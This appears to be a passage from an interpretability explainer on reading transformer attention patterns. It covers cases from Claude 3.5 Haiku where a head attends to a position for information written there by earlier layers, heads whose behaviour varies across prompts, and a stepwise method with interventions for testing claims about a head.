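A token deep in a transformer may hold information from elsewhere in the text. Luger and colleagues noticed that when one head in Claude 3.5 Haiku attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast", it put 87% of its weight on an unrelated "a" in "we've had a real laugh". The text was about a trip to Zambia and had mentioned Chikumbuso, a Zambian organisation. An earlier head had attended from "a" to that name and written Zambian features at the position of "a", and the later head responded to those features rather than to the word itself.

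Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" reduced the weight on "a" from 0.87 to 0.08. With the other African countries, the median weight was 0.27. The head attends much less when the two countries match, but most other countries also produced far less attention than "Ivory Coast", so a mismatch alone doesn't explain the original weight.

This resembles the problem Jain and Wallace raised with recurrent encoders. In the first layer of a transformer, the residual stream at a position mainly represents the token at that position. After several layers, the token that labels a cell of the heat map may poorly describe what the head reads there.

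### What a few examples can miss

The behaviour a head shows on a chosen prompt may be only one of several behaviours it has. Luger and colleagues examined a head that earlier work had linked to measuring the width of a line of text. On ordinary text, the head also attends from the second part of a year to the first, such as from "776" to "1", and from the end of a long word to its beginning. All three patterns are easy to see, but they are largely unrelated.

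The examples also suggested that the head connects the two parts of any year from 1000 to 1999. Varying the year in a fixed sentence showed that the head connects them strongly only for years up to 1986. Neither the attention patterns nor the decomposed logits had revealed this limit.

Conversely, controlled prompts can make a head look simpler than it is. For the head that attended to "a", Luger and colleagues wrote 185 sentences that each list five cities as belonging to one country, although one of the cities is foreign. In 98% of the sentences, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any other. But in ordinary text, many of the head's strongest examples didn't clearly fit this pattern, and some weren't about places at all.

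### Reading a pattern in order

These problems suggest an order of work in which each step checks an assumption that the next one needs:

1. Choose a single attention row and note its query position, its length and which prediction it is supposed to explain. An average over many rows can hide sharp choices.
2. Record the sink mass, then rescale the remaining weights. If the sink has nearly everything, check the length of its value vector before calling the head inactive.
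3. Determine whether the content distribution is nearly one-hot or spread out. If it is spread out, describe the group of tokens and don't name a single source.
4. Multiply each weight by its value vector after the output matrix, and compare the contributions, if possible along the direction that a later component uses.
5. Trace what earlier layers had written at the attended position. Until then, attribute the information to the position and not to the word.
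6. Decompose the logit of the top token and of its closest competitors to find out why it won.
7. Repeat this on ordinary texts of the intended length, including texts that should not trigger the supposed behaviour.
8. Intervene in the model, and compare the result with the same intervention on other tokens or heads.

The intervention has to match the claim:

| Claim | Intervention | Result that supports it |
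|---|---|---|
| The head is inactive here | Remove its output at this position | The prediction hardly changes |
| The head copies from this position | Replace that position's value vector with one from another text | The prediction follows the new content |
| The head averages over many tokens | Replace the value vectors of growing groups of tokens | The output shifts gradually, with no single token decisive |
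| A feature made the token win | Suppress that feature only where the head computes its keys | The weight moves elsewhere |

If intervening on a head leaves the prediction unchanged, the head may still matter, because another head may have compensated. Freezing the other heads' attention patterns, as Kamath and colleagues did, reduces this problem. A changed prediction can also mislead if the intervention puts the model in a state that never occurred in training. For example, deleting a strong sink inflates every other token's contribution. Replacing the sink's value vector with its average over many texts leaves the other contributions unchanged and tests whether the head depends on anything specific from that token.
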